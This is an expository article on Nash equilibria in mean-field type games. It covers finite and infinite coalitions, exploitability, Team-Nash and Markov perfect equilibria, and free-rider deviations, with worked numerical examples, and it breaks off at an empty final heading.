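# Nash equilibria in mean-field type games: definitions, unilateral deviation and existence

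## What is a mean-field type game?

A mean-field type game has a finite number of decision-makers whose payoffs depend on probability distributions that each of them can shift alone. These distributions usually describe large groups. For example, two ride-sharing companies might each direct thousands of cars in the same city. Each company's payoff depends on how the two fleets are spread over the districts, and the position of any one car hardly matters. *Mean-field games among teams* (Subramanian, Kumar and Mahajan, 2023) gives this example and another in which firms pool the electricity demand of many customers and compete in one power market. The usual solution concept is the Nash equilibrium, in which no decision-maker gains by changing strategy alone.

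### Games, mixed strategies and Nash's theorem

A game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff for each player for every combination of actions. A policy is a player's rule for choosing an action. When the players act once and simultaneously, a policy is a choice of action. For example, suppose an evader and a pursuer each go to site A or site B. If they go to different sites, the evader receives 1 and the pursuer receives −1. If they meet, both receive 0. The table lists the evader's payoff first.

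| | Pursuer at A | Pursuer at B |
|---|---|---|
| **Evader at A** | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| **Evader at B** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

A best response is a policy that maximizes a player's payoff given the other players' policies. A Nash equilibrium is a list of policies, one for each player, in which every policy is a best response to the others. No cell of the table is a Nash equilibrium, because the evader would do better by switching sites if the two meet, and the pursuer would do better by switching if they miss each other.

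An equilibrium appears once the players may use mixed strategies, that is, probability distributions over actions. Suppose the evader goes to A with probability $p$ and the pursuer, independently, with probability $q$. The evader's expected payoff is the probability that they miss each other:

$$p(1-q)+(1-p)q = p+q-2pq.$$

At $q=1/2$ this equals 1/2 for every $p$, so the evader cannot gain by changing $p$. Likewise, the pursuer cannot gain by changing $q$ when $p=1/2$. Therefore $p=q=1/2$ is a Nash equilibrium, and it is the only one. If the pursuer chose A with probability greater than 1/2, the evader would always go to B, and the pursuer would then do better to choose B too.

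John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players, each with finitely many actions, has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies. The theorem doesn't establish how many equilibria there are or whether they are good for the players. It relies on players caring about their expected payoff, which is linear in each player's own probabilities (in the formula above, the graph against $p$ is a straight line when $q$ is fixed). Payoffs in a mean-field type game may not be linear in this way.

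### From single agents to a mean field

Most of the games in this literature run over many periods and involve many individuals, called agents. An agent has a state $x$, such as its location, and takes an action $a$, such as "stay" or "move". Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state. For example, a move might succeed with probability 0.8 and otherwise leave the agent where it was. The agent collects a reward $r_t$ in each period $t$, and its total is the discounted sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 in every period gives a total of 10. Some authors minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, which changes only the sign.

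Rewards and transition probabilities may also depend on where all the other agents are. With a thousand agents and two sites, there are $2^{1000}$ possible lists of positions, which is too many to work with. But if the agents are interchangeable, only the share of them in each state matters. The list of these shares is called the empirical distribution, and in this example it has 1,001 possible values.

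The share of agents who go to A is nearly predictable in a large group. If $N$ agents each go to A independently with probability $p$, this share has mean $p$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. For $p=1/2$, the standard deviation is 5 percentage points with 100 agents, 0.5 with 10,000, and 0.05 with a million.

Over several periods the argument needs one more step, because agents who react to the distribution are reacting to each other and so are no longer strictly independent. In the first period, however, the distribution is almost a fixed quantity. An agent that reacts to it reacts to something close to a constant, which leaves the agents' next states almost independent, and the reasoning starts again from there. Probabilists call this propagation of chaos, "chaos" being their word for independence. In the limit of infinitely many agents the distribution $\mu_t$ moves by a deterministic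 rule,

$$\mu_{t+1}(x') = \sum_x \mu_t(x) \sum_a \pi(a\mid x,\mu_t)\, P(x'\mid x,a,\mu_t),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the policy attaches to action $a$ and $P$ is the transition probability. In words: count the agents in each state, split them by action, and send each part on to its next states in the right proportions. The limiting distribution is the mean field. The name comes from physics, where one replaces the countless forces among particles by their average effect.

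Individual randomness averages out in a large population because it is independent across agents. A storm that stops every car in the city does not average out, no matter how many cars there are. *Discrete-Time Mean Field Type Games* (Lambrecht and Laurière, 2025) includes such shared shocks, some of which hit every group and others only one. The mean field is then also random, because it is the distribution of an agent's state given the shocks that have occurred.

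### Mean-field game, mean-field control and mean-field type game

Three different problems use a mean field and have confusingly similar names. A traffic example helps tell them apart. Suppose a very large number of cars must get from one town to another by either a wide road or a narrow one. The wide road always takes one hour, and the narrow road takes $s$ hours when a share $s$ of all cars use it. The three problems differ in who decides which road the cars take.

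If every driver decides selfishly, and each is negligible, so that changing roads does not affect $s$, this is a mean-field game. Laurière (2025), in *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games Beyond Perfect Homogeneity*, defines the equilibrium of such a game by two conditions: the policy is a best response to the mean field, and the mean field is the one that arises when everybody follows that policy. In this example, the equilibrium puts every car on the narrow road. The narrow road is faster as long as $s$ is below 1, so drivers keep switching to it until the trip takes an hour on either road.

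Now suppose one planner directs all the cars to minimise the average travel time, $s \cdot s + (1-s)\cdot 1$. This is mean-field control. The best share is one half, and the average trip takes 45 minutes. In *Mean Field Games and Mean Field Type Control Theory*, Bensoussan, Frehse and Yam (2013) compare the two definitions, which differ only slightly in form. Let $J(v,m)$ be the cost of policy $v$ when the distribution is $m$. In the mean-field game, one minimises $J(v,m)$ over $v$ with $m$ held fixed, whereas in mean-field control one minimises $J(v,m^v)$, where $m^v$ is the distribution that $v$ produces, so changing the policy also changes the distribution.

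Finally, let two firms own half the cars each. If firm 1 sends a share $s_1$ of its fleet down the narrow road and firm 2 sends $s_2$, the narrow road takes $(s_1+s_2)/2$ hours and firm 1's average travel time is

$$s_1\,\frac{s_1+s_2}{2} + (1-s_1).$$

This is smallest at $s_1 = 1 - s_2/2$. By symmetry, firm 2's best response is $s_2 = 1 - s_1/2$, and the only solution to both equations is $s_1 = s_2 = 2/3$. Each firm accounts for the delay its cars cause one another but ignores the delay they cause its rival. This is a mean-field type game, in which each firm solves a control problem for its own cars and the firms' choices together form a Nash equilibrium.

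| Problem | Who chooses | What stays fixed when a chooser weighs a change | Share on the narrow road | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field game | every driver | the mean field | 100% | 60 min |
| Mean-field control | one planner | nothing | 50% | 45 min |
| Mean-field type game | two firms | the other firm's policy | 67% | 47 min |

With $m$ firms of equal size, the equilibrium share is $m/(m+1)$. One firm reproduces the planner's answer, ten firms bring the average trip to 55 minutes, and as $m$ grows the result approaches that of the selfish drivers. More generally, Laurière notes that infinitely many groups lead to a mean-field game in which each player solves its own control problem. Adding cars to each firm does not have this effect, since each of two firms still visibly influences the traffic whether it runs a thousand cars or a continuum of them. Subramanian and colleagues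 point out that this changes the mathematics, because the usual proofs for mean-field games rely on each player's influence vanishing, which does not happen in a game among a fixed number of teams.

A game with several populations is therefore not necessarily a mean-field type game. Fujii (2020), in *Probabilistic Approach to Mean Field Games and Mean Field Type Control Problems*, distinguishes games in which all agents are selfish, games in which agents cooperate within every population, and games in which they cooperate within only some populations. Only the second kind gives the mean-field type game between firms. The choice of model can change the economic results considerably. In an energy-market model from *Mean-Field-Type Game Theory with Rosenblatt Noise* (2025), supply should fall to nearly zero when production and storage become extremely expensive. It does in the mean-field type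 game, but in the version with infinitely many negligible producers, one of the cost coefficients drops out of the equilibrium and supply fails to respond.

### Two uses of the name

The traffic firms illustrate the later of two meanings of "mean-field type game". Tembine (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive Mean-Field-Type Games with Lp-norm Drifts*, uses the earlier one, which covers any game in which payoffs, or the motion of the state, depend on the probability distribution of states and actions as well as on the states and actions themselves. Such a game doesn't need many players, and can have just one. In Tembine's example, the single controller of an air-conditioning system chooses whether to heat, cool or do nothing, with the aim of keeping the variance of the room temperature low. These choices change the distribution of the temperature.

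Variance is the standard example because no ordinary expected payoff can reproduce it. An expected payoff is an average over outcomes, so it is linear in the distribution, and a half-and-half mixture of two distributions gives a payoff halfway between theirs. Variance is not linear. A certain payment of 0 and a certain payment of 2 each have variance 0, but a half-and-half mixture of them has variance 1. *Mean-Field-Type Games in Engineering* (Djehiche, Tcheukam and Tembine, 2016) therefore treats expected payoffs as the special case in which the distribution enters linearly. It also includes a player whose payoff is the expected reward minus a multiple of the reward's standard deviation.

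Djehiche and colleagues also distinguish the distribution of a player's own state from the distribution of everybody else's. A player always influences the distribution of its own state, even though its influence on the others' distribution may vanish as the population grows. They object that mean-field games assume very many interchangeable and individually negligible players, whereas engineering systems have a finite number of decision-makers, some of them easily identified, such as Google or Tesla. In one of their examples, several users of a network invest in its security, and each of them loses when the final security level has a high variance. A user's best investment rule then depends on both the current level and its expected value, whereas in a standard control problem the current level would be enough.

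Lambrecht and Laurière use the term in its later sense, describing mean-field type games as a model of very large teams under central planners. In *Reinforcement Learning for Finite Space Mean-Field Type Games*, Shao, Shen and Laurière (2024) call such a team a coalition, its members agents, and the decision-maker who chooses their policy the central player. The coalitions exist from the start, and none form or dissolve during play. Subramanian and colleagues call the decision-maker a virtual player, who observes the distributions of all teams and gives every agent in its own team the same probabilities for taking each action in each state.

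A crowd version of the evader and the pursuer shows that the two uses meet. Call it the two-site game. An evading coalition puts a share $p$ of its agents at site A, a pursuing coalition puts a share $q$ of its own there, the evading central player receives $(p-q)^2$ and the pursuing one receives minus that amount. The evader does well when the two crowds are distributed differently. Now compare this with the expected payoff in the matrix game:

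$$(p-q)^2 = \underbrace{(p+q-2pq)}_{\text{chance of missing each other}} - \;p(1-p)\; - \;q(1-q).$$

The last two terms are variances. If a player's position counts as 1 at A and 0 at B, and the player is at A with probability $p$, the variance of the position is $p(1-p)$. So the same formula describes two situations. In one, two central players divide their crowds between the sites, and $p$ is the share of a player's agents at A. In the other, two individuals randomise, $p$ is the probability that a player is at A, and the evader's payoff is the probability of escape minus the variances of both positions.

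The translation works in general. A central player's policy determines the probability distribution of a representative agent's state, and the coalition's average reward is a function of that distribution and the corresponding ones in the other coalitions, which fits Tembine's definition. In the other direction, one can replace a single player who dislikes variance with infinitely many independent copies who share one objective. Translating in both directions leads to McKean–Vlasov dynamics, in which the state's evolution depends on its own probability distribution. In both cases, Nash's theorem no longer guarantees an equilibrium, because $(p-q)^2$ is quadratic in $p$, not linear.

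The match is exact only for infinite coalitions, because a finite coalition has a random empirical distribution. If a central player tosses one coin for the whole coalition, the coalition's distribution becomes random too, and it then corresponds to the single player's distribution conditional on the coin. Tembine's definition is also wider, since it lets several players act on the same state. A similar arrangement occurs in *A stability property in mean field type differential games* (2019), where two players steer a single mass of agents and neither has a coalition of its own.

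### Where the name comes from

Djehiche and colleagues trace the ideas behind mean-field games to the traffic theory of the 1950s, in which John Wardrop postulated that all routes in use take equally long and that no unused route would be quicker. This is the selfish drivers' equilibrium described above. In the 1980s the economists Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Rosenthal formulated the two conditions, best response and consistency, for games that unfold over time. Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions coined the term "mean field games" in papers of 2006 and 2007. Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines independently developed the same approach at about that time, aiming to find approximate equilibria for large finite populations.

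The term "mean-field type" entered the literature through control theory. Daniel Andersson and Boualem Djehiche used it in 2011 for equations whose coefficients depend on the distribution of the solution, and a 2012 paper by John Hosking had a differential game "of a mean-field type" in its title. In 2013, Bensoussan and colleagues distinguished mean-field games from mean-field type control. They also covered coalitions, with several communities of many agents each, but their equilibrium is among individual agents, who choose their own policies and deviate one at a time. They did not cover the game between central players, which came later.

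In *Nonasymptotic mean-field games*, Tembine (2014) objected that a continuum of decision-makers is rarely seen in practice and that the approximation is meaningless for networks with few members. A tutorial on mean-field-type games followed in the same year. The definition in *Mean-field-type games* (Tembine, 2017) is again based on payoffs that depend on distributions and does not mention large coalitions. The coalition literature nevertheless cites that article as the origin of its own concept, which has no settled name. Subramanian and colleagues used the name "mean-field games among teams", and Laurière lists "team-against-team mean field problems" and "teamwise mean field competitions" as further labels for similar problems.

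## How is a Nash equilibrium defined for finite and for infinite coalitions?

Every definition of a Nash equilibrium in mean-field type games requires that no central player can raise its coalition's payoff by changing only its own policy. The definitions differ in the size of the coalitions, the information a policy may use, and whether the condition must hold for one starting distribution or for all. Shao and colleagues treat finite and infinite coalitions in one model.

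### Finite coalitions

The game has $m$ coalitions. Coalition $i$ has $N_i$ agents, each of whom is in one of finitely many states and chooses from finitely many actions. These sets may differ between coalitions. In period $t$, $\mu_t^i$ is the empirical distribution of coalition $i$, and $\mu_t=(\mu_t^1,\dots,\mu_t^m)$ is the list of all these distributions. Three functions describe coalition $i$:

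- $p^i(x'\mid x,a,\mu)$ is the probability that an agent in state $x$ who takes action $a$ moves to state $x'$ when the distributions are $\mu$.
- $r^i(x,a,\mu)$ is the reward that this agent collects in the current period.
- $\pi^i(a\mid x,\mu)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$.

The central player chooses $\pi^i$, while the rules of the game fix $p^i$ and $r^i$. Because all three functions depend on the whole list $\mu$, one coalition can obstruct another's movements as well as lower its rewards. Guan, Afshari and Tsiotras (2023), in *Zero-Sum Games between Large-Population Teams*, give an example with a Blue and a Red team on a network of two nodes. Blue agents try to move from node 1 to node 2, and they succeed more often if Blue outnumbers Red at node 1. With two Blue agents and one Red agent at node 1, and another Red agent at node 2, each Blue agent's attempt succeeds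 with probability 0.625. If both try, the probability is 0.39 that both arrive, 0.47 that exactly one does, and 0.14 that neither does.

All agents in a coalition follow the same policy and draw their actions independently. So a central player can tell every agent at a site to leave with probability one half, but it can't guarantee that exactly half of them leave. The policy also doesn't depend on the date or the past. If the same list $\mu$ occurs in periods 3 and 50, an agent in a given state uses the same probabilities both times.

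The central player wants to maximise the average discounted reward of its agents,

$$J^{i,N}(\pi^1,\dots,\pi^m)=\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i}\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\, r^i(x_t^{ij},a_t^{ij},\mu_t)\Big],$$

where $x_t^{ij}$ and $a_t^{ij}$ are the state and action of agent $j$ in coalition $i$. Although only $\pi^i$ directs coalition $i$, the payoff depends on all $m$ policies, since the others also move $\mu_t$. If the agents of a coalition draw their starting states independently from the same distribution, they all expect the same total, and the average is simply what any one of them expects.

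A policy profile $(\pi_*^1,\dots,\pi_*^m)$ is a Nash equilibrium of the finite game if

$$J^{i,N}(\pi^i;\pi_*^{-i})\;\le\; J^{i,N}(\pi_*^i;\pi_*^{-i})\qquad\text{for all } i\in\{1,\dots,m\}\text{ and all }\pi^i\in\Pi^i.$$

Here $\Pi^i$ is the set of policies available to central player $i$, and $\pi_*^{-i}$ stands for the equilibrium policies of the other central players.

"For all $i$" means that the inequality must hold for each central player separately, so it does not cover two central players changing their policies at the same time. "For all $\pi^i\in\Pi^i$" means that the deviating player may switch to any policy in its set, however different from the old one. Enlarging $\Pi^i$ adds inequalities, so a profile that is an equilibrium for a narrow set of deviations may not remain one for a wider set. Because the inequality is $\le$ rather than $<$, a central player may have other policies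 that are just as good as its equilibrium policy, as the evader does in the matrix game when the pursuer picks each site with probability one half.

$\pi_*^{-i}$ appears on both sides, so the other central players keep the same rules, though their behaviour under those rules may change. For example, if the pursuers' rule is "go where most evaders are now", an evading coalition that changes its policy will also change where the pursuers go. In the mean-field games with several populations that Laurière defines, by contrast, the distributions stay fixed when a single agent deviates.

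### Infinite coalitions

Now let every $N_i$ go to infinity. The list $\mu_t$ stops being random, and one representative agent per coalition is enough to compute payoffs. This agent takes action $a_t^i$ with probability $\pi^i(a_t^i\mid x_t^i,\mu_t)$, moves according to $p^i$, and expects the total

$$J^{i}(\pi^1,\dots,\pi^m)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\, r^i(x_t^{i},a_t^{i},\mu_t)\Big].$$

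In the infinite game, an expectation over the agent's own randomness replaces the average over the coalition. Shao and colleagues define the equilibrium by the same inequality as for the finite game, with $J^i$ in place of $J^{i,N}$ and the same quantifiers and policy sets.

The payoffs do change, and the difference is easy to compute in the two-site game. To express that game in this model, let all agents of both coalitions start at a depot. Each goes to site A or site B, spends one period there and then retires. With the evaders as coalition 1, an evader's reward in every period is $(\mu^1(A)-\mu^2(A))^2$, and a pursuer's is minus that amount. Both rewards are zero at the depot and after retirement, because nobody is at A then. The only choices that matter are the probabilities $p$ and $q$ with which evaders and pursuers go to A. In the infinite game, $p$ and $q$ are also the shares of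 the two coalitions that arrive at A, so an evader receives $(p-q)^2$, ignoring a constant discount factor.

With finite coalitions the shares fluctuate around $p$ and $q$, and the evader's expected payoff is

$$(p-q)^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{N_1}+\frac{q(1-q)}{N_2}.$$

The extra terms are the variances of the two shares. With one agent in each coalition, the formula reduces to $p+q-2pq$, so the matrix game is the smallest case of the finite two-site game. For $p=0.8$ and $q=0.5$, the evader expects 0.50 with one agent on each side, 0.0941 with a hundred, and 0.09 in the limit.

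### A game whose state is a list of distributions

In the infinite game one can leave the individual agents out of the description altogether. Fix the list $\mu$. The policy $\pi^i$ then becomes a decision rule $\bar a^i$, which specifies, for each state $x$, the probabilities $\bar a^i(a\mid x)$ of the actions. The coalition's average reward in the current period follows from $\mu$ and this rule:

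$$\bar r^i(\mu,\bar a^i)=\sum_x \mu^i(x)\sum_a \bar a^i(a\mid x)\, r^i(x,a,\mu).$$

The current list of distributions $\mu$ and the decision rules of all the central players determine the next list. This gives an ordinary game with $m$ players, in which a state is a list of distributions and an action is a central player's decision rule.

| | For an agent | For a central player |
|---|---|---|
| **State** | its own state $x$ | the list $\mu$ of all distributions |
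| **Action** | a single action $a$ | a decision rule $\bar a^i$ for the whole coalition |
| **Transition** | random | deterministic |
| **Policy** | probabilities $\pi^i(a\mid x,\mu)$ | a function from lists $\mu$ to decision rules |

For example, suppose agents at A and B can stay or try to move, and a move succeeds with probability 0.8. A decision rule is then a pair of numbers, the probability of trying to leave A and the probability of trying to leave B. If the whole coalition is at A and the rule tells agents to try to leave with probability 0.5, each agent's next location is uncertain, but the central player knows that 40% of the coalition will be at B. By varying the rule, it can bring the share at B to anything from 0 to 80%. Guan and colleagues use this to restate the problem again, with central players, called coordinators, who choose the next distribution directly from those they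 can reach. The set of reachable distributions usually has fewer dimensions than the set of decision rules.

The two descriptions are equivalent as long as each central player chooses one decision rule for each $\mu$. One can read $\pi^i(a\mid x,\mu)$ as a function of the agent's state and the distributions together, or as a function that maps the distributions to a decision rule for the agents. Guan and colleagues note that the correspondence between these two readings is one-to-one.

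The central player's choice can be deterministic even when the decision rule it chooses contains probabilities. For example, "everybody leaves A with probability one half" is a single action with a predictable result. If the central player instead tossed a coin to choose between "everybody leaves" and "everybody stays", the next distribution itself would be random. Shao and colleagues first treat the central player's policy as a deterministic function of $\mu$, and later allow it to be a random choice among decision rules. Lambrecht and Laurière include this shared randomness in the agents' policy, which depends on the agent's state, the distributions and a random signal common to the coalition.

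In their game over distributions, the central player also chooses a slightly different kind of action, a joint distribution of states and actions, such as "30% of the coalition is at A and stays, 20% is at A and leaves, and 50% is at B and stays". The shares at each site must add up to the fraction of the coalition currently there. Unlike a decision rule, this action does not specify what agents would do at an empty site. Lambrecht and Laurière prove that every profile in the agents' game, and every unilateral deviation from it, has a counterpart in the game over distributions with the same payoffs. The result also covers shared shocks, which make the transitions between distributions random again.

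The new game has few players, but its state can be a long list of numbers. In one example from Shao and colleagues, two coalitions move through four rooms of 25 cells each, so the state consists of 200 numbers.

### Equilibrium from one start and from every start

The payoff $J^i$ also depends on where the agents begin, although the notation above hides this. If the starting list $\mu_0$ is given, the equilibrium inequality compares payoffs from that list only. After restating the game in terms of distributions, Shao and colleagues require more. Let $\bar v^i(\mu,\bar\pi)$ be the total that coalition $i$ expects when the game starts at $\mu$ and the central players use the profile $\bar\pi$. Then $\bar\pi_*$ is an equilibrium if

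$$\bar v^i(\mu,\bar\pi_*)\;\ge\;\bar v^i\big(\mu,(\bar\pi^i,\bar\pi_*^{-i})\big)\qquad\text{for all } i,\text{ all }\mu\text{ and all }\bar\pi^i.$$

A single profile must now satisfy the equilibrium condition at every $\mu$, so it is also an equilibrium from any particular starting distribution. The converse fails because play from one start may never reach most distributions, and a policy can prescribe poor actions at those distributions without affecting the payoff from that start.

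Such prescriptions can matter, because they may be the reason why the distribution never occurs. Suppose a ride-sharing company considers entering a city served by an incumbent, and let $e$ be the share of the newcomer's cars that are in the city. In each period, the incumbent earns $2-e$ per car at normal fares and $1-e$ at reduced fares. A newcomer's car in the city earns 1 if the incumbent charges normal fares and loses 1 if it charges reduced fares. Outside the city it earns nothing, and entering or leaving takes one period. (Rewards here depend on the other central player's action, which the restated model allows.)

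Suppose the incumbent reduces fares whenever $e>0$, and the newcomer keeps its cars outside and withdraws any that are inside. These policies form an equilibrium from $e=0$, because entry would bring the newcomer only losses and the incumbent already earns 2 per period, the most it can get. They do not form one from $e=1$, because the incumbent would gain by keeping normal fares. It would then earn 1 in the first period instead of 0, and the newcomer's cars leave in either case.

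Reduced fares never help the incumbent here, since the newcomer's policy depends on $e$ and not on the fares. In an equilibrium from every start, the incumbent must therefore charge normal fares at every $e$. The newcomer then brings in its whole fleet, after which the incumbent earns 1 per period. The two definitions thus allow different outcomes when the game starts with an empty city, and not just from starts that seem far-fetched, because an equilibrium from one start can rest on a threat that the incumbent would not want to carry out.

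Lambrecht and Laurière explicitly include the starting distribution in their model and allow it to be random. Their payoff is an average over the possible starting distributions, weighted by their probabilities. A fixed start is the special case in which one distribution has probability 1. A bad prescription does not affect this average if it applies at a distribution that has probability zero as a start and that play never reaches later. The claim that each start has an equilibrium is weaker than the claim that one profile is an equilibrium from every start, because it allows a different profile for each start.

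### Exploitability

When a profile is not an equilibrium, it is useful to know how much the central players could gain by deviating. The exploitability of central player $i$ is the gain from its best unilateral deviation, and Shao and colleagues add these gains together:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^m\big(B^i(\pi)-J^i(\pi)\big),\qquad B^i(\pi)=\max_{\rho\in\Pi^i}J^i(\rho;\pi^{-i}).$$

Here $\pi$ is the whole policy profile, and $B^i(\pi)$ is the highest payoff central player $i$ could get if the others keep their policies.

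Exploitability is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. The maximum in each term is taken over a set that includes the current policy $\pi^i$, so it is at least $J^i(\pi)$ and no term is negative. The sum is therefore zero if and only if every term is zero, which means that no central player can gain by changing only its own policy, as the definition of a Nash equilibrium requires.

In the two-site game with infinite coalitions, if 80% of the evaders and 50% of the pursuers go to A, the evader receives $(0.8-0.5)^2=0.09$ and the pursuer receives $-0.09$. Against $q=0.5$, the evader would do best to send everybody to the same site, either one, for a payoff of 0.25. The pursuer could get 0 by matching the evaders with $q=0.8$.

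| | Current payoff | Best deviation | Payoff after deviating | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Evader** | 0.09 | $p=0$ or $p=1$ | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| **Pursuer** | −0.09 | $q=0.8$ | 0 | 0.09 |

The exploitability is $0.16+0.09=0.25$. Each gain is calculated with the other side's strategy held fixed. If both central players deviated at once, to $p=1$ and $q=0.8$, the evader would receive 0.04, less than before.

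In a zero-sum game the current payoffs cancel, so the players' gains from deviating add up to the most the evader can get against $q$ minus the least it can get with $p$. In the two-site game this difference is $\max(q,1-q)^2$, which is never below 1/4, so no pair $(p,q)$ is an equilibrium. *Common Information Belief based Dynamic Programs for Stochastic Zero-sum Games* (2021) relates equilibria between two competing teams to the game's lower and upper values. The lower value is the most that the maximising team can guarantee itself, and the upper value is the lowest limit that the minimising team can impose on it. If the two values are equal, any pair of optimal strategies is an equilibrium between the teams, and if an equilibrium exists, the two values are equal.

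The maximum in the definition of exploitability exists only if there is a best deviation. *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* (2026) instead uses a supremum, the smallest number that no deviation's payoff exceeds. The proof above still works, and the definition also covers cases where deviations can get arbitrarily close to a payoff that none of them reaches. The paper deals with ordinary mean-field games, so its formula has a single term, the gain of one agent who deviates while the population's distribution stays fixed.

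If exploitability equals $\varepsilon$, no central player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating, so the profile is an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. Conversely, if each of $m$ players can gain at most $\varepsilon$, exploitability is at most $m\varepsilon$. Exploitability is measured in units of payoff, so multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies it by ten. Like the payoffs, it depends on the starting distribution $\mu$. A profile is an equilibrium from every start only if exploitability is zero at every $\mu$, and finding zero at a few test distributions doesn't establish that.

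### Team-Nash and Markov perfect equilibrium

Subramanian and colleagues use the term Team-Nash equilibrium, which they take from *Dynamic Games among Teams with Delayed Intra-Team Information Sharing* (2021). For finite coalitions, their condition is almost the same as the finite definition above. Central players minimise costs over a fixed number of periods $T$, so the inequality is reversed. The agents again share a policy and randomise independently, but here the policy may depend on the date and the whole history of the mean fields.

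They also define a mean-field Markov perfect equilibrium. "Markov" means that policies use only the current mean field and the date. "Perfect" means that no central player can gain by deviating, starting from any date and any mean field. Like the equilibrium from every start, it therefore excludes threats such as the incumbent's. Every mean-field Markov perfect equilibrium is a Team-Nash equilibrium, but some Team-Nash equilibria are not mean-field Markov perfect.

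| Equilibrium | Coalitions | A policy uses the agent's own state and... | Where deviations must not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, finite game | finite | current distributions | from the given start |
| Shao and colleagues, infinite game | infinite | current distributions | from the given start |
| Shao and colleagues, restated | infinite | current distributions | from every distribution |
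| Team-Nash, Subramanian and colleagues | finite | date and all distributions so far | from the given start |
| Mean-field Markov perfect | finite or infinite | date and current distributions | from every date and distribution |

To compute such equilibria, Subramanian and colleagues replace the game among teams with a game among virtual players (the central players), whose actions are decision rules called "prescriptions". This game resembles the game over distributions described above, except that the next mean field is random because the coalitions are finite.

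They first show that the current mean field and the decision rule are enough to compute the probabilities for the next mean field and the expected cost of the current period, without using earlier mean fields. The number of agents in each state and the decision rule determine the probabilities for how many agents take each action, and these determine the probabilities for how many end up in each state. This result depends on all members of a coalition using the same policy. In the finite game of Guan and colleagues, teammates may use different policies, so the probabilities also depend on which agent is in which state, and the mean field alone no longer determines them.

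In their main equivalence theorem, Subramanian and colleagues show that the game among teams and the game among virtual players have matching equilibria. To translate a policy into a virtual player's strategy, one fixes the history of mean fields and reads off the decision rule. Applying that rule to each agent's state translates the strategy back into a policy. The proof compares a profile with its translation period by period. The same history of mean fields produces the same decision rules in both games, and the same mean field and rules give the same probabilities for the next mean field. By induction, each sequence of mean fields and rules has the same probability in both games. These probabilities determine each coalition's expected costs, so the expected costs are also equal.

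If a Team-Nash equilibrium translated into a profile that was not an equilibrium among the virtual players, some virtual player $k$ could lower its cost by switching strategy on its own. The new strategy would translate back into a policy for coalition $k$, and the other coalitions' policies would stay the same because each coalition's translation is separate. Since the costs are equal in both games, coalition $k$ could also have lowered its cost in the game among teams, which contradicts the assumption that the original profile was a Team-Nash equilibrium. The same argument works in the other direction.

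The argument works only if every deviation in one game has a counterpart in the other. If virtual players could choose randomly among decision rules but their agents had no common signal, a virtual player might have a profitable deviation that its agents could not carry out. The theorem avoids this problem because a virtual player's strategy assigns one decision rule to each history. Lambrecht and Laurière allow random choices among rules, so their agents' policies need the common signal.

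Working with virtual players makes it possible to characterise a Markov perfect equilibrium by going backwards from the last period. Let $V_t^k(z)$ be the lowest cost that virtual player $k$ can expect from period $t$ onwards when the mean fields are $z$ and the others follow their equilibrium strategies. In the last period, this is the lowest expected cost of a single period. In earlier periods,

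$$V_t^k(z)=\min_{\gamma^k}\Big\{\ell_t^k(z,\gamma^k)+\mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}^k(Z_{t+1})\big]\Big\},$$

where $\gamma^k$ is a decision rule, $\ell_t^k$ is the coalition's expected cost in period $t$, and $Z_{t+1}$ is the next list of mean fields, which depends on everybody's decision rules. A profile of Markov strategies is a Markov perfect equilibrium if and only if each virtual player's decision rule attains this minimum at every date and every $z$.

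This condition identifies an equilibrium but does not guarantee that one exists. Each virtual player's minimum depends on the rules that the others choose at the same $z$, so all of them must attain their minima at once. Checking the condition can also take a lot of computation. A coalition of 100 agents with four possible states has 176,851 possible distributions, and two such coalitions have about 31 billion pairs. Infinite coalitions have a continuum of distributions, but the next distribution is certain once the decision rules are fixed, so the expectation drops out of the equation.

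## Whose deviations does the equilibrium rule out?

In a Nash equilibrium of a mean-field type game, no central player can gain by changing its policy alone. Shao and colleagues call such changes "unilateral deviations at the coalition level". A single agent may still gain by disobeying, and two central players may gain by changing their policies together. Whether a coalition could gain by giving its agents different instructions depends on which policies the definition allows.

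### A single agent

Suppose all agents of a coalition start at position 2 on a line and act once. An agent who moves by $a$ pays $a^2$ for the move, plus the square of the coalition's average position afterwards. There is no other coalition, so an equilibrium is simply the central player's optimum. If everybody moves by $a$, each agent pays

$$a^2+(2+a)^2,$$

which is smallest at $a=-1$. The coalition ends up at position 1, and each agent pays $1+1=2$.

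In an infinite coalition, one agent that doesn't move leaves the average position unchanged. It avoids the cost of moving, so its total cost is only 1. If all agents reason this way, nobody moves, the average position stays at 2, and each agent's cost is 4. The equilibrium is therefore $a=-1$ in the mean-field type game and $a=0$ in the mean-field game. Adding other coalitions doesn't remove the conflict, because a central player who takes their policies as fixed still faces a problem of this kind.

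The deviator lowers its own cost but slightly raises the cost of every other agent. In a coalition of 1,000, an agent who stays put while the others move reduces its cost by almost 1, to 1.002. The cost of each of the other 999 agents rises by about 0.002, for a total increase of about 2.

*From Nash Equilibrium to Social Optimum and vice versa* (Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues, 2023) defines the Price of Instability as the most that a lone deviator can reduce its cost, which is 1 in this example. The paper also studies populations in which a share of the agents act selfishly while the rest keep following the planner's original policy. If a share $d$ stays put here, the average position is $1+d$. Each of these free riders has a cost of $(1+d)^2$, and each agent who still moves has a cost of $(1+d)^2+1$.

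| Share staying put | Average position | Cost of staying put | Cost of moving by −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one agent | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 25% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 2.56 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| all but one agent | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Free riders do better than under full cooperation as long as they make up less than about 41% of the coalition. Above that share, their cost, too, exceeds 2, but each of them would still do worse by moving.

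### A whole coalition

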